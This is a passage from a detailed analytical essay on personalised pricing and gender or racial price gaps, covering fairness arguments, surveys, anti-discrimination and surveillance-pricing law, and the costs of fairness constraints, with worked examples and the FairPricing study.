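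This answers the retailer who says that every price has a reason, because a pattern of prices can be harmful even when each price is reasonable. But Eidelson is mainly concerned with jobs, loans and other opportunities, and paying a few pounds more for headphones affects anyone's prospects much less. His argument also requires that intervening would help. In his example, a bank relaxes its criteria to lend to more Black applicants, many of whom then default and end up worse off than without a loan. In the running example, returning to the uniform price would raise average surplus for both women and men, but it would also stop some men from buying.

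### A pattern that no customer can see

A woman who is offered the product at 60 doesn't see that other customers pay 40, or that most of them are men, so she can't object or ask for the lower price. Haggling and sales at least give customers a chance to respond.

Steinberg argues that buyers and sellers compete for the surplus from each sale, and that personalised pricing based on large amounts of data makes this competition unfair. The seller knows what the customer would pay, and the customer gains little by shopping around if every other seller knows it too. Markets exist partly to give people the chance to come out ahead, so a practice that removes that chance defeats their purpose.

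The argument is strongest against a seller who can predict willingness to pay perfectly and has no serious competitors. Real predictions are much cruder. The retailer in the running example leaves women an average surplus of 6.60, and a rival that charged 50 could win some of the customers offered 60.

Steinberg doubts that sellers could make personalised pricing fair just by disclosing it, as they could if secrecy were all that made the contest unfair. He imagines a seller telling Bill that a set of DVDs will cost him $40, because that is the most he would pay, and that Alex will pay $16. The message is transparent, but it is insulting because it shows that the seller doesn't treat its customers as equals.

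Disclosure to individuals would also leave the gap between groups hidden. A woman who is told that her price is personalised still doesn't know the average prices for women and men. Only the seller, or someone with data on many customers, can calculate those averages, so customers can contest a gap only if somebody publishes it.

### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that most people would dislike being told that prices differ between customers. In 2005 Joseph Turow and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US adults. Mazrekaj and colleagues report that 76% said it would bother them to learn that others paid less for the same products. Coker and Izaret add that 87% rejected the idea that an online store could charge people different prices during the same hour. When asked about a shop that charged them less to keep their custom, 72% still disapproved.

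How prices differ also matters. *The Impact of Algorithmic Price Discrimination on Consumers’ Perceived Betrayal* cites research that found people think paying more than another customer is less fair than facing prices that vary between shops or over time. Some people act on such feelings. Mazrekaj and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with over 50,000 customers, in which people bought less from a retailer after finding out that it had sold the same item to others for less.

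The surveys measure what people think, and a majority can be wrong about what is fair, as Coker and Izaret believe this one is. Mazrekaj and colleagues count people's discomfort as a harm in itself, which makes the surveys relevant whether or not the discomfort is justified. The 2005 answers are also two decades old, and the questions were about price differences between individual customers. Someone who minds paying more than a neighbour might mind a gap between ethnic groups much more.

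### Which group pays more, and for what

Krugman's objection applies equally to gaps against men and gaps against women. For Hellman and Eidelson, it matters which group pays more. Higher prices for a group with less money and fewer opportunities add to its existing disadvantage, while higher prices for a better-off group may reduce the other group's disadvantage. On these grounds, Tinder's higher prices for people over 30 would be easier to defend if its older users were generally richer, though an unemployed 45-year-old would still pay more than a 25-year-old banker.

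Whether a gap is unfair also depends on the product. Kallus and Zhou prefer equal average prices for consumer goods, but for what they call public-interest goods, such as vaccines and mosquito nets, they care more about how many people get the product. A vaccine protects other people as well as the buyer, so a price difference that gets more people vaccinated has a benefit that a price difference on headphones lacks.

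For some essential products, however, checking for equal access misses the burden of higher prices. If everyone with a certain illness buys a medicine whether it costs 40 or 60, people charged 60 buy it at the same rate as people charged 40, but have 20 less for food and rent. An auditor should compare prices for products that people can't do without, and both prices and purchase rates for products that some people can't afford.

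### How gaps add up across sellers

A gap that is trivial at one shop can add up across a shopper's total spending. Suppose a woman buys one item from each of 20 retailers, where the average price is 50 and women pay 2 more than men on average. Each retailer would meet a tolerance of 2.5, but women would pay 40 more on average for a basket worth 1,000. If half of the gaps favoured women and half favoured men, they would cancel out, but an auditor who looked at only one seller couldn't tell which was the case.

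How often a woman faces a higher total than a man also depends on whether sellers use the same information. Suppose 20 retailers each charge 60 to customers with some feature and 40 to everyone else, and 70% of women and 30% of men have each feature. Women then face an average total of 1,080 and men 920. If all the retailers use the same purchase history, 30% of women get the lowest price everywhere, and a randomly chosen woman faces a higher total than a randomly chosen man 49% of the time. If each retailer uses a different feature, and the features are unrelated among people of the same gender, each customer's total tends to be close to the average for their gender. The woman then faces the higher total more than 99% of the time.

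This weakens Lippert-Rasmussen's point about variation within groups. Many women pay less than many men at a single shop, but hardly any pay less in total across 20 shops that use different data. The total comes close to a surcharge for being a woman, although no retailer has recorded anyone's gender.

Personalised prices at one seller can also affect what customers buy elsewhere. *Monopolistic personalized pricing with a data advantage and cross-market harm* (Matsushima, 2026) models two monopolies that sell to the same customers, who have a fixed budget to split between the two. One has enough data to personalise its prices and the other charges everyone the same. Personalisation can increase the first firm's sales, but it leaves customers with less to spend at the second. When budgets are tight enough, total surplus falls because the loss in the second market exceeds the gain in the first,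 and a study of the first firm alone would miss that loss.

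## What the law prohibits

None of the laws below sets a maximum average price gap for shops. To show that the retailer in the running example broke the law, someone would have to prove, depending on the law, that the retailer used gender, that a neutral rule disadvantaged women, or that personal data influenced the price at all.

| What someone must prove | Main examples | Role of the average price gap | The retailer with a gap of 8 |
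|---|---|---|---|
| The seller used the protected attribute | Most US law on shop prices | A reason to investigate, but not proof | No breach |
| A neutral rule disadvantaged a group | EU law, US lending and insurance rules, New York City | Partial evidence | Has to justify its prices |
| Personal data influenced the price | Recent US state and city laws | Irrelevant | Depends on how it presents the discount |

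### Proof that the seller used the protected attribute

Most US anti-discrimination law on shop prices covers only direct discrimination. An 1866 federal statute gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, including purchases. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court held that claimants under this statute must show they would have got a different result if not for their race.

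California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers more characteristics, but it also generally requires intent. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), low-income women challenged a landlord's requirement that tenants earn at least three times the rent, arguing that it excluded more women than men. The state's supreme court held that an unequal effect alone did not violate the Act.

Under laws like these, the gap of 8 doesn't establish a breach, because the retailer never uses gender. A paired test is much better evidence.

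The group that pays more on average may not be the group with a claim of direct discrimination. If the retailer uses purchase history and takes 3 off for every woman, women still pay 5 more on average, but men have the claim because only women get the discount. In *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that discounts for women at car washes and nightclubs broke the Unruh Act.

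Direct use is easiest to prove when a company announces it. Tinder openly charged users aged 30 and over about twice as much as younger ones for Tinder Plus, and defended this by saying that younger people had less money. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a California appeal court allowed a customer's case to proceed, holding that a generalisation about an age group's incomes could not justify charging all its members more.

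A seller that bases prices on a proxy for a protected characteristic can still break discrimination law. In the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a public swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man therefore paid 75p while his wife, also 61, paid nothing. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council had only wanted to help pensioners. Purchase history is much less closely tied to gender than state pension age was. A retailer that used such a loose proxy in order to charge women more could still be liable, but proof of that intent would have to come from its documents or staff.

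New York (since 2020) and California (since 2023) also ban different prices for "substantially similar" goods marketed to women and men. Under both laws, similarity depends on the goods' materials, intended use, design and brand, and a difference in colour does not count as substantial. In California, two brands with the same owner count as the same brand, but a women's razor and a men's razor from rival manufacturers would not qualify as substantially similar. Sellers can defend a higher price with a gender-neutral reason, such as labour or materials.

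These laws address the pink tax, so they don't apply to a retailer that charges customers different prices for the same headphones. An older California law, from 1995, prohibits businesses from charging more for a service because of the customer's gender. A hairdresser can charge more for a haircut that takes longer, but not because the customer is a woman.

### Proof that a neutral rule disadvantaged a group

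EU law on goods and services prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. A 2000 directive covers racial and ethnic origin, and a 2004 directive covers sex. Under both, a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the seller shows that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the seller.

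An average price gap can supply part of those facts. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a rule based on neighbourhood. A Bulgarian electricity company had put meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that a "particular disadvantage" need not be especially serious, and it allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to rely on the directive because the rule had affected her too. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017) it held that a lender had not discriminated by ethnic origin when it asked people born outside the EU for extra identification, since country of birth alone does not determine ethnicity. Anyone relying on the Italian car insurance audit, which found higher quotes for drivers born in Morocco, would have to address that ruling.

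A gap of 8, together with evidence that more women than men have the purchase history, would probably be enough to require the retailer to justify its prices. The retailer could say that it wants to earn more from customers who are willing to pay more, but the Court of Justice has not settled whether that is a legitimate aim for a shop. Even if it is, the retailer would struggle to show that personalised prices are necessary, because it would make a profit at a uniform price.

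Heidary and colleagues call The Princeton Review's postcode prices a typical example of indirect discrimination, but that leaves out whether the prices could be justified. Under EU law, the fact that Asian Americans faced the top price more often would have raised the question of indirect discrimination, and the company would then have had to prove its claims about costs and local competition.

The EU directives on goods and services don't cover age, so national law determines whether age-based prices like Tinder's are legal. Protection also varies on other grounds, and Heidary and colleagues report that wealth or social status is a protected characteristic in 11 of the 27 member states. They also asked 727 Dutch consumers about 25 grounds for personalised prices. Respondents' views mostly matched the law, but they disliked pricing by intelligence or physical appearance about as much as pricing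 on prohibited grounds.

### Insurance after *Test-Achats*

The 2004 directive made an exception for insurers, letting member states permit different premiums for women and men if accurate statistics showed that sex affected the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck the exception down because it had no time limit and so defeated the directive's purpose. Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the EU have had to charge women and men who are alike in other respects the same premium for new contracts, even where the average risks of women and men differ.

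The ruling concerns the direct use of sex in pricing, so an insurer could comply with it while charging men more on average. In guidelines on the ruling, the European Commission said that insurers could still price by engine size, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right.

Colorado's 2021 statute covers insurers' use of external consumer data, such as purchasing habits, and of algorithms that use such data. Unfair discrimination under the statute has three elements: the data or algorithm correlates with a protected characteristic, the result is disproportionately negative for that group, and the harm exceeds what losses and other insurance costs can reasonably explain. A raw gap helps to prove the second element, but proving the third requires something like the cost-adjusted gap.

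The statute and the rules on how life, car and health insurers must govern their models are in force, but the quantitative testing rule with the 5% threshold is still a draft. New York's Department of Financial Services issued final guidance in July 2024. The department expects insurers to check whether their systems have disproportionate effects on protected groups, whether those effects have a legitimate explanation and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The guidance interprets existing law and sets no maximum gap.

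### US lending, and the few places where shops face an effects test

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to all credit from US lenders, and the federal Fair Housing Act applies to their home loans. Regulators and courts have long used a three-step test. First, the claimant must show that a policy causes a disparity. The lender must then show a legitimate business need for the policy. If the lender does so, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory policy that would meet the same need.

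In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but that a claimant who shows a statistical disparity must also identify the policy that caused it. An auditor's finding of an average gap in interest rates would therefore not be enough on its own to support a claim.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. An audit of a lender therefore depends on which version of the regulation applied when the lender made the loans. The regulation can't overturn the Supreme Court's ruling on the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage borrowers have a stronger basis for disparate-impact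 claims than people with car loans or credit cards.

Shops rarely face an effects test in the US, but New York City's Human Rights Law contains one. If a policy has a disparate impact on a protected group, the business must prove that the policy has a significant relationship to a significant business objective. New Jersey adopted similar rules under its anti-discrimination law in December 2025. The retailer could face no liability in Los Angeles but have to justify the same gap of 8 in New York City.

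Canadian law can also apply to unintended effects. In November 2026 the Ontario Human Rights Commission warned retailers that personalised pricing could breach the province's Human Rights Code, and that the impact on customers matters rather than the firm's intention (Dino, 2026, *Ontario Human Rights Commission warns surveillance pricing could violate Human Rights Code*). Its hypothetical examples included a woman who pays more than men for a late-night ride and a person with a mobility disability who pays more for food delivery. The warning doesn't bind a tribunal, but it suggests that retailers in Ontario should not rely on removing gender from their data to comply with the Code.

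### Proof that personal data influenced the price

Lawmakers in several US states and cities regulate the use of personal data in pricing, whether or not any group pays more. They usually call the practice "surveillance pricing".

| Measure | Status | Sellers covered |
|---|---|---|
| New York State disclosure law | In force since 10 November 2025 | Most sellers, but not insurers or most financial firms |
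| New York State ban | Passed in June 2026, unsigned on 13 November | Most sellers, but not insurers |
| New York City ban | Passed on 12 November 2026, awaiting signature on 4 December | Most sellers, with some regulated activities exempt |
| Seattle ban | Signed on 5 October 2026 | Large grocery retailers |
| Maryland and Connecticut bans | Enacted by June 2026 | Food retailers and delivery services |
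| New Jersey ban | Enacted by August 2026 | Grocery retailers |

New York's disclosure law requires sellers to state in capital letters, next to a personalised price, that an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data. Each violation can cost up to $1,000. The law's text, New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025), does not mention protected groups. The retailer could comply by showing the notice to every customer, and the gap would still be 8. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the law as a breach of free speech, but a federal court rejected the challenge, as Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) reports. Heidary and colleagues note that EU law also requires sellers to disclose automated personalised pricing, but not the factors behind it.

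The One Fair Price Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2026, would replace the disclosure requirement with a ban on personalised pricing. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). She had not signed it by 13 November, and its supporters feared that she would negotiate changes that weakened it (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). It would take effect 180 days after she signed it. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one.

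For anyone measuring a gap, the bill's exceptions matter more than its main prohibition. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would bar the retailer from quoting 60 to one customer and 40 to another because of their purchase histories. But the retailer could charge a list price of 60 and give a coupon for 20 to customers without the history, which would leave the gap at 8. The bill permits a discount based solely on what a customer has bought from that seller before, if the seller discloses that it uses purchase history, does not combine it with other personal data, and gives the discount to everyone who meets the published criteria.

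Such a discount must also comply with federal, state and local anti-discrimination law. The effects test therefore still applies in New York City, where the retailer might have to justify a gap that the state ban does not prohibit.

The bill would prohibit some other practices that create gaps. It would be illegal for a retailer to add 3 to the price for anyone who browses women's clothing, and nobody would have to prove that browsing is a proxy for gender. The ban would also apply if the retailer used browsing data to charge half of the women 30, the other half 70 and every man 50, even though the average gap would be zero.

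It is less clear whether the bill bans pricing by location. It excludes from "personal data" any location that a customer knowingly provides and that the seller uses to assess local supply and demand. A company that asked for ZIP codes and cited local competition, as The Princeton Review did, might therefore fall outside the ban. The bill also exempts insurers altogether. As a result, it largely does not cover two of the best-documented settings for racial price gaps in the US.

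A companion bill in New York dealt with protected groups more directly and would have barred food and drug retailers from using data on legally protected characteristics in pricing (BillTrack50's *Protecting Consumers and Jobs from Discriminatory Pricing Act* (2025)). It would also have banned electronic shelf labels. The state Assembly declined to vote on it (WSHU's *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive* (2026)).

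Seattle's law does name protected characteristics. Large grocers may not use race, gender, employment status, browsing history, social media activity or chatbot conversations to charge customers different prices (Lynch, 2026, *Seattle Mayor Wilson signs first-of-its-kind grocery pricing law*; this Lynch is a local reporter, not the insurance actuary). Ordinary coupons and open discounts for groups such as veterans remain legal. The bill also let stores base discounts for loyalty scheme members on their purchase history, if the store disclosed the criteria (GeekWire, *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores*).

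The New York City Council passed its ban 44 to 5. The bill allows fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exempts "bona fide" discounts. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports it, but on 4 December intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed it as awaiting a signature. Under the city's charter, a bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days.

Connecticut bans personalised pricing by food sellers and requires its disclosure more generally. New Jersey's ban lets shoppers sue, according to the privacy group EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. California's Assembly had approved a bill by June 2026 (ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All*), but Smalley's November list of states with bans did not include California.

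### Whether to ban the practice or police its effects

Supporters of bans argue that personalised pricing can discriminate by race (EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban*, 2026) and that its victims have no way of knowing. The retail analyst Neil Saunders told Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that shoppers can hardly detect personalised prices. Discrimination cases brought by individual customers are therefore likely to miss most price gaps. A ban that results in one price for everyone removes the gaps without anyone having to measure them.

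A regulator enforcing a ban still has to prove that a seller used personal data. Lars Erickson of the Seattle Metro Chamber of Commerce was right to tell the city council that "price variation is not proof of surveillance pricing" (KNKX, 2026). The Seattle mayor's office cited the Instacart investigation as evidence for the law (*City Leaders Announce New Grocery Affordability Policy*), but Instacart attributed the price differences to random tests, which a ban on personal data might not cover. The regulator would need the seller's code or records to check such an explanation.

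Critics say bans will mostly destroy discounts. The trade association NetChoice (2026) told New York City's council that its bill would cover everyday personalised discounts that make groceries more affordable. Uber objected that small restaurants on Uber Eats use search history and past orders to decide whom to offer discounts, and would lose out to national chains. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, replied that the bill would not affect discounts (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). Each side would be partly right under the state bill, which would still let a restaurant reward its own past customers or make a one-off offer to new ones, but would ban discounts based on what someone had searched for.

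The Business Council of New York State's *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), which criticises an earlier version of the state bill, accepts a ban on charging individuals more than the standard price and objects only to a ban on charging them less. However, a seller can turn a surcharge into a discount by raising the standard price. The gap between the retailer's prices of 60 and 40 is a surcharge of 20 if the list price is 40 and a discount of 20 if it is 60. The state bill limits this by requiring discounts to start from a price that the seller has genuinely offered to the public for a reasonable time.

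A ban could raise prices for poorer customers, but neither side has measured how personalised grocery discounts affect people on low incomes. The exceptions could also disadvantage them. A grocery trade group in Seattle warned that tying personalised discounts to loyalty schemes penalises people who can't afford to join. GeekWire gives the example of DoorDash, whose membership costs $10 a month.

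Bans are least convincing as a remedy for group gaps when they have wide exceptions. Lawmakers still allowed discounts based on purchase history, partly to answer the critics, but purchase history is the variable that produces the gap of 8. Banning those discounts too would have removed more of the gap, but also some offers that customers value.

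## Reducing the gap and what that costs

A retailer that wants a smaller average price gap can stop using gender, stop using the variables that stand in for it, limit the gap when it sets prices, build the limit into its estimate of demand, or charge everyone the same. These options differ widely in how much of the gap they remove and how much profit they cost.

### Removing gender and its proxies

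In the running example, removing gender leaves the gap of 8 unchanged, because the retailer never used gender and the gap comes from purchase history. Removing gender can even widen a gap. If the retailer takes 3 off the price for every woman, the gap is 5, and deleting the gender field returns it to 8. Strack and Yang expect bans on using a protected attribute to have little effect on sellers whose data contain many proxies for it.

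If the retailer deletes purchase history too, it has nothing left to personalise on. It charges everyone 47.5, the gap disappears, and profit per customer falls from 11.33 to 10.08. But a real retailer has many other variables, and some contain much of the same information. Suppose it deletes purchase history but still records which marketing emails people open, and this record correctly identifies 90% of customers with the history and 90% of those without it. The most profitable prices are then 56.88 and 41.25. It charges the higher price to 66% of women and 34% of men, so the gap is 5 (0.32 × 15.63). Profit per customer is 10.86.

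A retailer that kept purchase history and limited the gap to 5 would earn more, at 11.16. The retailer that relies on emails misjudges one customer in ten and loses sales as a result.

### Limiting the gap when setting prices

To apply a limit, the retailer keeps its demand estimates and looks for the most profitable prices that comply. In the running example, the gap is 0.4 times the difference between the two prices, so under a limit of 4 the prices can differ by at most 10.

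Many pairs of prices satisfy this, such as 60 and 50, or 50 and 40, but the best pair is the one that loses the least profit. Moving a customer's price by d from its most profitable level reduces the expected profit from that customer by d²/g. If the retailer cuts the higher price by a and raises the lower one by b, it must minimise a²/100 + b²/60 subject to a + b = 10. The minimum is where a/100 = b/60, which gives a = 6.25 and b = 3.75. The prices are therefore 53.75 and 43.75.

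| Limit on the gap | Price with the history | Price without | Profit per customer | Women's average surplus | Men's average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (gap of 8) | 60 | 40 | 11.33 | 6.60 | 4.73 |
| 4 | 53.75 | 43.75 | 11.02 | 8.15 | 4.75 |
| 2.5 | 51.41 | 45.16 | 10.74 | 8.82 | 4.83 |
| 0 | 47.50 | 47.50 | 10.08 | 10.04 | 5.05 |

Halving the gap costs the retailer 0.31 per customer. Removing it costs four times as much, 1.25, because each price moves twice as far and the loss grows with the square of the price change. Near the most profitable price, a small cut costs almost nothing because extra sales make up for nearly all of the lost margin. Each further cut costs more because extra sales make up for less of it. Reducing the gap from 8 to 7 costs 0.02 per customer, whereas reducing it from 1 to 0 costs 0.29.

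Eliminating the gap requires a uniform price here only because the retailer has a single variable. If it also had useful customer data unrelated to gender, it could still use that data to charge different prices.

### Why a limit usually needs data on gender

The retailer never puts gender into its pricing formula, but it needs to know that 70% of women and 30% of men have the purchase history to work out that a price difference of 10 produces a gap of 4. Without any such data, it can only be sure of keeping the gap to 4 by keeping all prices within 4 of one another. The most profitable prices are then 50 and 46. Profit falls to 10.53 and the gap to 1.6, so the retailer gives up 0.49 per customer to reduce the gap further than required.

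Inferring gender from names is a cheaper substitute, but mislabelling makes the gap look smaller than it is. If the retailer mislabels 10% of each gender at random, a measured gap of 4 means a true gap of 5. To comply with a limit of 4, the retailer would have to aim for a measured gap of 3.2.

Using gender in the price itself would be cheaper still. Kallus and Zhou prove that a seller facing linear demand earns less revenue if it equalises average prices without using the attribute than if it uses it. In the running example, the retailer could charge women 55 with the history and 37 without it, and men 65 and 43. Both groups then face an average of 49.6 and profit is 11.13, so removing the gap costs 0.20 instead of 1.25. A ban on using gender therefore makes equal averages considerably more expensive. Customers of either gender without the history would prefer these prices to the uniform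 47.5. In a special case of their model, Kallus and Zhou likewise find that some customers in both groups do better when the seller uses the attribute. But a man with the history pays 10 more than a woman with the same history, which is direct discrimination.

A limit on averages is also easy to get around. Suppose the retailer goes back to prices of 60 and 40, but quotes 840 to one man in every hundred, chosen from those without the history. Men's average rises from 46 to 54 and the gap is zero. The retailer loses only the sales it would have made to those men, about 0.03 per customer, and no woman pays any less. Elmachtoub and colleagues add a maximum price for each individual to prevent this. Measuring the distance between the two price distributions would also reveal it, because the Wasserstein distance rises from 8 to 15.6.

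### FairPricing and its second model

With two prices, anyone can work out the best compromise by hand, but a model that sets prices from many variables needs a way to account for the gap during training. Chen and colleagues built such a system, FairPricing, for a retailer whose customers belong to a social network.

FairPricing starts with a neural network that combines each customer's data with the data of their friends. It turns them into 128 numbers, the model's internal representation of that customer, and a final step turns these numbers into a price. Gender is not an input. Training, however, uses it in two ways, through a penalty on the price gap and through a second model that tries to work out each customer's gender from the 128 numbers. The first model adjusts itself to minimise

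−(average profit) + λ × |average price gap| − φ × (second model's error),

while the second model tries to make its own error as small as possible. The weights λ and φ determine how much profit the first model will give up for a smaller gap and for a representation that reveals less about gender.

The second model guards against proxies. If the 128 numbers have the same distribution among women and men, then so does any price calculated from them, which is price parity. In practice, training two models against each other often fails to converge, so Chen and colleagues added the penalty on the gap as a more direct safeguard. Their second model was also a linear classifier, the simplest kind, which could miss a complicated pattern that still reveals gender. Its failure to predict gender is therefore weaker evidence of equal distributions than the theory requires.

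The profit term is based on the unusual assumption that customers compare prices with their friends. They become less likely to buy if they are offered a price above their friends' average, and more likely to buy if it is below.

The tests used 2012 data on two groups of users, of 67,796 and 66,569 people, from the Slovak social network Pokec. The profiles and friendships were real, but the product and the willingness to pay were simulated. In the first group, the upper limit of a user's willingness to pay was 80 minus their age, adjusted by set amounts for hobbies, education and region, with 60 added for users of one gender. The retailer knew this formula, so the tests did not cover errors in estimating demand.

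The tolerance of 0.5 was strict, given unit costs of 80 and 70. The table gives averages over five runs for one version of the system, including results with each safeguard removed.

| Pricing method | First group: profit | First group: gap | Second group: profit | Second group: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | 5.90 | 0 | 5.89 | 0 |
| FairPricing | 10.85 | 0.16 | 10.92 | 0.14 |
| Without the second model | 10.85 | 0.34 | 10.93 | 0.25 |
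| Without the gap penalty | 10.81 | 3.41 | 10.89 | 1.03 |
| Without either | 11.08 | 5.80 | 11.04 | 1.65 |

Together, the two safeguards cut the gap by more than 90% and profit by only 1% to 2%. The penalty accounted for most of the reduction and met the tolerance by itself, whereas the second model alone did not meet it in either group. Profit fell steadily as the penalty weight λ increased, but the gap was smallest at a λ of about 0.1 to 0.2 and rose slightly at higher values.

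Leaving gender out of the inputs may have mattered more than either safeguard. In the first group, an extra 60 in the upper limit would raise the most profitable price by about 30 if the retailer could see gender and customers ignored their friends' prices. Yet the gap without safeguards was only 5.80, probably because the other variables predicted gender poorly. In the running example, by contrast, the proxy contains all the information about demand that gender could provide.

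The large advantage over a uniform price depends partly on the assumption about friends. FairPricing charged more to people with many friends, so many users saw that they paid less than their friends, which raised their demand in the simulation by about 76% on average. But most of the advantage remains without this effect. A version that ignored friendships when setting prices earned 10.21 and 9.77, with gaps of 0.27 and 0.32.

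Some failures also don't show up in the averages. Another version earned the most in the first group (11.94), and its average gap was 0.43 with a standard error of 0.16. Five runs can't vary that much around 0.43 unless at least one had a gap above 0.5.

FairPricing was less reliable when many customers were missing from its training data. When the researchers trained it on at least 60% of the users and then added new ones, its price gap did not differ significantly from a freshly trained model's. When they trained it on 30%, so that more than half of the customers it priced were new, the gap exceeded the tolerance. Its profit was still over 97% of the freshly trained model's, so a retailer that monitored only profit would probably not have noticed the larger gap.

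### Building the limit into the demand estimate

Elmachtoub and colleagues compare two stages at which a seller can apply a limit. The seller can estimate demand as accurately as possible and apply the limit when choosing prices, as in the table for the running example. Or it can apply the limit earlier, by choosing the demand estimate that best fits the data among those whose most profitable prices comply. With the second approach, whoever sets the prices can maximise profit without considering fairness, which is convenient if a sales team or separate software does that job.

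The second approach relies on deliberately inaccurate estimates. In the running example, the true values of g are 100 and 60, but the retailer's two estimates must differ by 20 for the prices to differ by 10. If the retailer has equally many records for the two types of customer, at the same past prices, the best-fitting pair of estimates is about 84.2 and 64.2. The estimate for customers with the history changes much more because changing it worsens the fit less. At a price of 50, lowering g from 100 to 84 changes the predicted share of buyers by 9 percentage points, whereas raising it from 60 to 76 would change the share by 17 points. The best-fitting estimates give prices of 52.1 and 42.1, each about 1.6 lower than when the limit applies at the pricing stage.

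The order reverses if the retailer aims to equalise purchase rates. With unrestricted prices, 40% of customers with the history buy and 33.3% of the others do. To narrow that difference, the retailer has to move the prices further apart.

| Aim | Limit applied when setting prices | Limit built into the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the difference in prices | 53.75 and 43.75 | 52.1 and 42.1 |
| Halve the difference in purchase rates | 61.25 and 38.75 | 62.6 and 39.5 |

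Customers therefore do better when a limit on prices is imposed in the demand estimate, whereas a limit on purchase rates is better for them at the pricing stage. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove this for small reductions when the two groups have markets of equal size and similar past prices. With other data, the result can be reversed.

Applying the price limit in the estimate rather than at the pricing stage raises average consumer surplus substantially, from 6.45 to 7.07, and lowers profit only slightly, from 11.02 to 10.98.

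Elmachtoub and colleagues found a similar pattern using the Swedish vaccine survey, comparing people on low and high incomes. When they aimed to cut the price gap by 40%, building the limit into the demand estimate raised consumer surplus by 11.4% and lowered profit by 0.65%, while applying it at the pricing stage changed neither noticeably. When they instead aimed to cut the difference in uptake by 40%, building the limit into the demand estimate lowered surplus by 43% and profit by 11%, while applying it at the pricing stage caused almost no loss in either.

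These figures are rough. The researchers simulated purchases from a demand model fitted to the survey and tested the prices on about 230 people, and uptake fluctuates as the limit tightens. But the risk of building a limit on purchase rates into the demand estimate looks real.

A third approach, common in machine learning, is to make the demand model equally accurate for both groups. If the model is already as accurate as the data allow, the only way to do this is to make it less accurate for the group it predicts better. It can then either underestimate what that group would pay, which lowers the group's prices, or overestimate it, which raises them. Both errors fit the data equally badly, so which one occurs depends on the retailer's software. In the Swedish data, this approach reduced consumer surplus by 5% to 9%.

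### Who gains and who is priced out

In the running example, a limit of 4 or less raises average surplus for both women and men, but a looser one can slightly reduce men's. At a limit of 7, men's average surplus is 4.71, compared with 4.73 without a limit. In other markets, a strict limit can reduce social welfare, meaning profit plus consumer surplus. *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) studies a seller that sets one price for each of two groups. It finds that, when demand is linear, narrowing the price gap a little raises social welfare, but narrowing it too much can make welfare lower than it would be with no limit.

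The reversal can happen when the seller stops serving some customers, as in the earlier version of the example in which customers without the purchase history would pay at most 40.

| Limit on the gap | Price with the history | Price without | Share without the history who buy | Profit plus surplus per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (gap of 12) | 60 | 30 | 25% | 13.88 |
| 6 | 49.29 | 34.29 | 14% | 15.08 |
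| 4 | 60 | 50 or more | 0% | 12.00 |

With a limit of 6, the retailer still sells to everyone. Below about 4.5, it earns more by returning to a price of 60 for customers with the history and quoting the others a price none of them will pay. Women with the history are no better off than before the limit, and everyone without it loses access. Most of those who lose access are men, but women's average surplus also falls, from 5.98 to 5.60. The retailer complies fully with the limit, and its profit falls too.

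Cohen and colleagues consider three aims other than equal prices: equal purchase rates, equal average surplus, and equal average willingness to pay among people who don't buy. With linear demand, moving towards either of the first two always lowers social welfare, and moving towards the third always raises it. A seller can't achieve all three and equal prices at once unless the groups have the same average willingness to pay, and often it can't achieve even two of the four. In the running example, a uniform price of 47.5 equalises prices and also the average willingness to pay of women and men who don't buy, which is 23.75 for both, but purchase rates and surplus still differ. A regulator therefore has to choose what to equalise before it chooses a limit.

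Strack and Yang show what a seller that knows exactly how much each customer would pay would do under the stricter condition of price parity. Without the rule, the seller would charge each customer that amount and leave them no surplus. To comply, it can pair each customer in one group with a customer in the other and quote both the same price. Suppose the unit cost is 20 and the groups are equal in size. If one person in a pair would pay 60 and the other 50, the seller charges 50 and both buy, which leaves the first with a surplus of 10. If one would pay 90 and the other 30, the seller earns more by charging 90 and losing the second sale.

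When the seller chooses the pairs to maximise profit, it prices out the customers who would pay the least, charges those who would pay the most their full willingness to pay, and leaves some of those in the middle with a surplus. People in the group with the lower willingness to pay can lose access even if the rule was meant to help them. Either group may gain more on average, depending partly on its size. The larger a group's share of the market, the more closely the seller fits prices to that group and the less surplus the group keeps.

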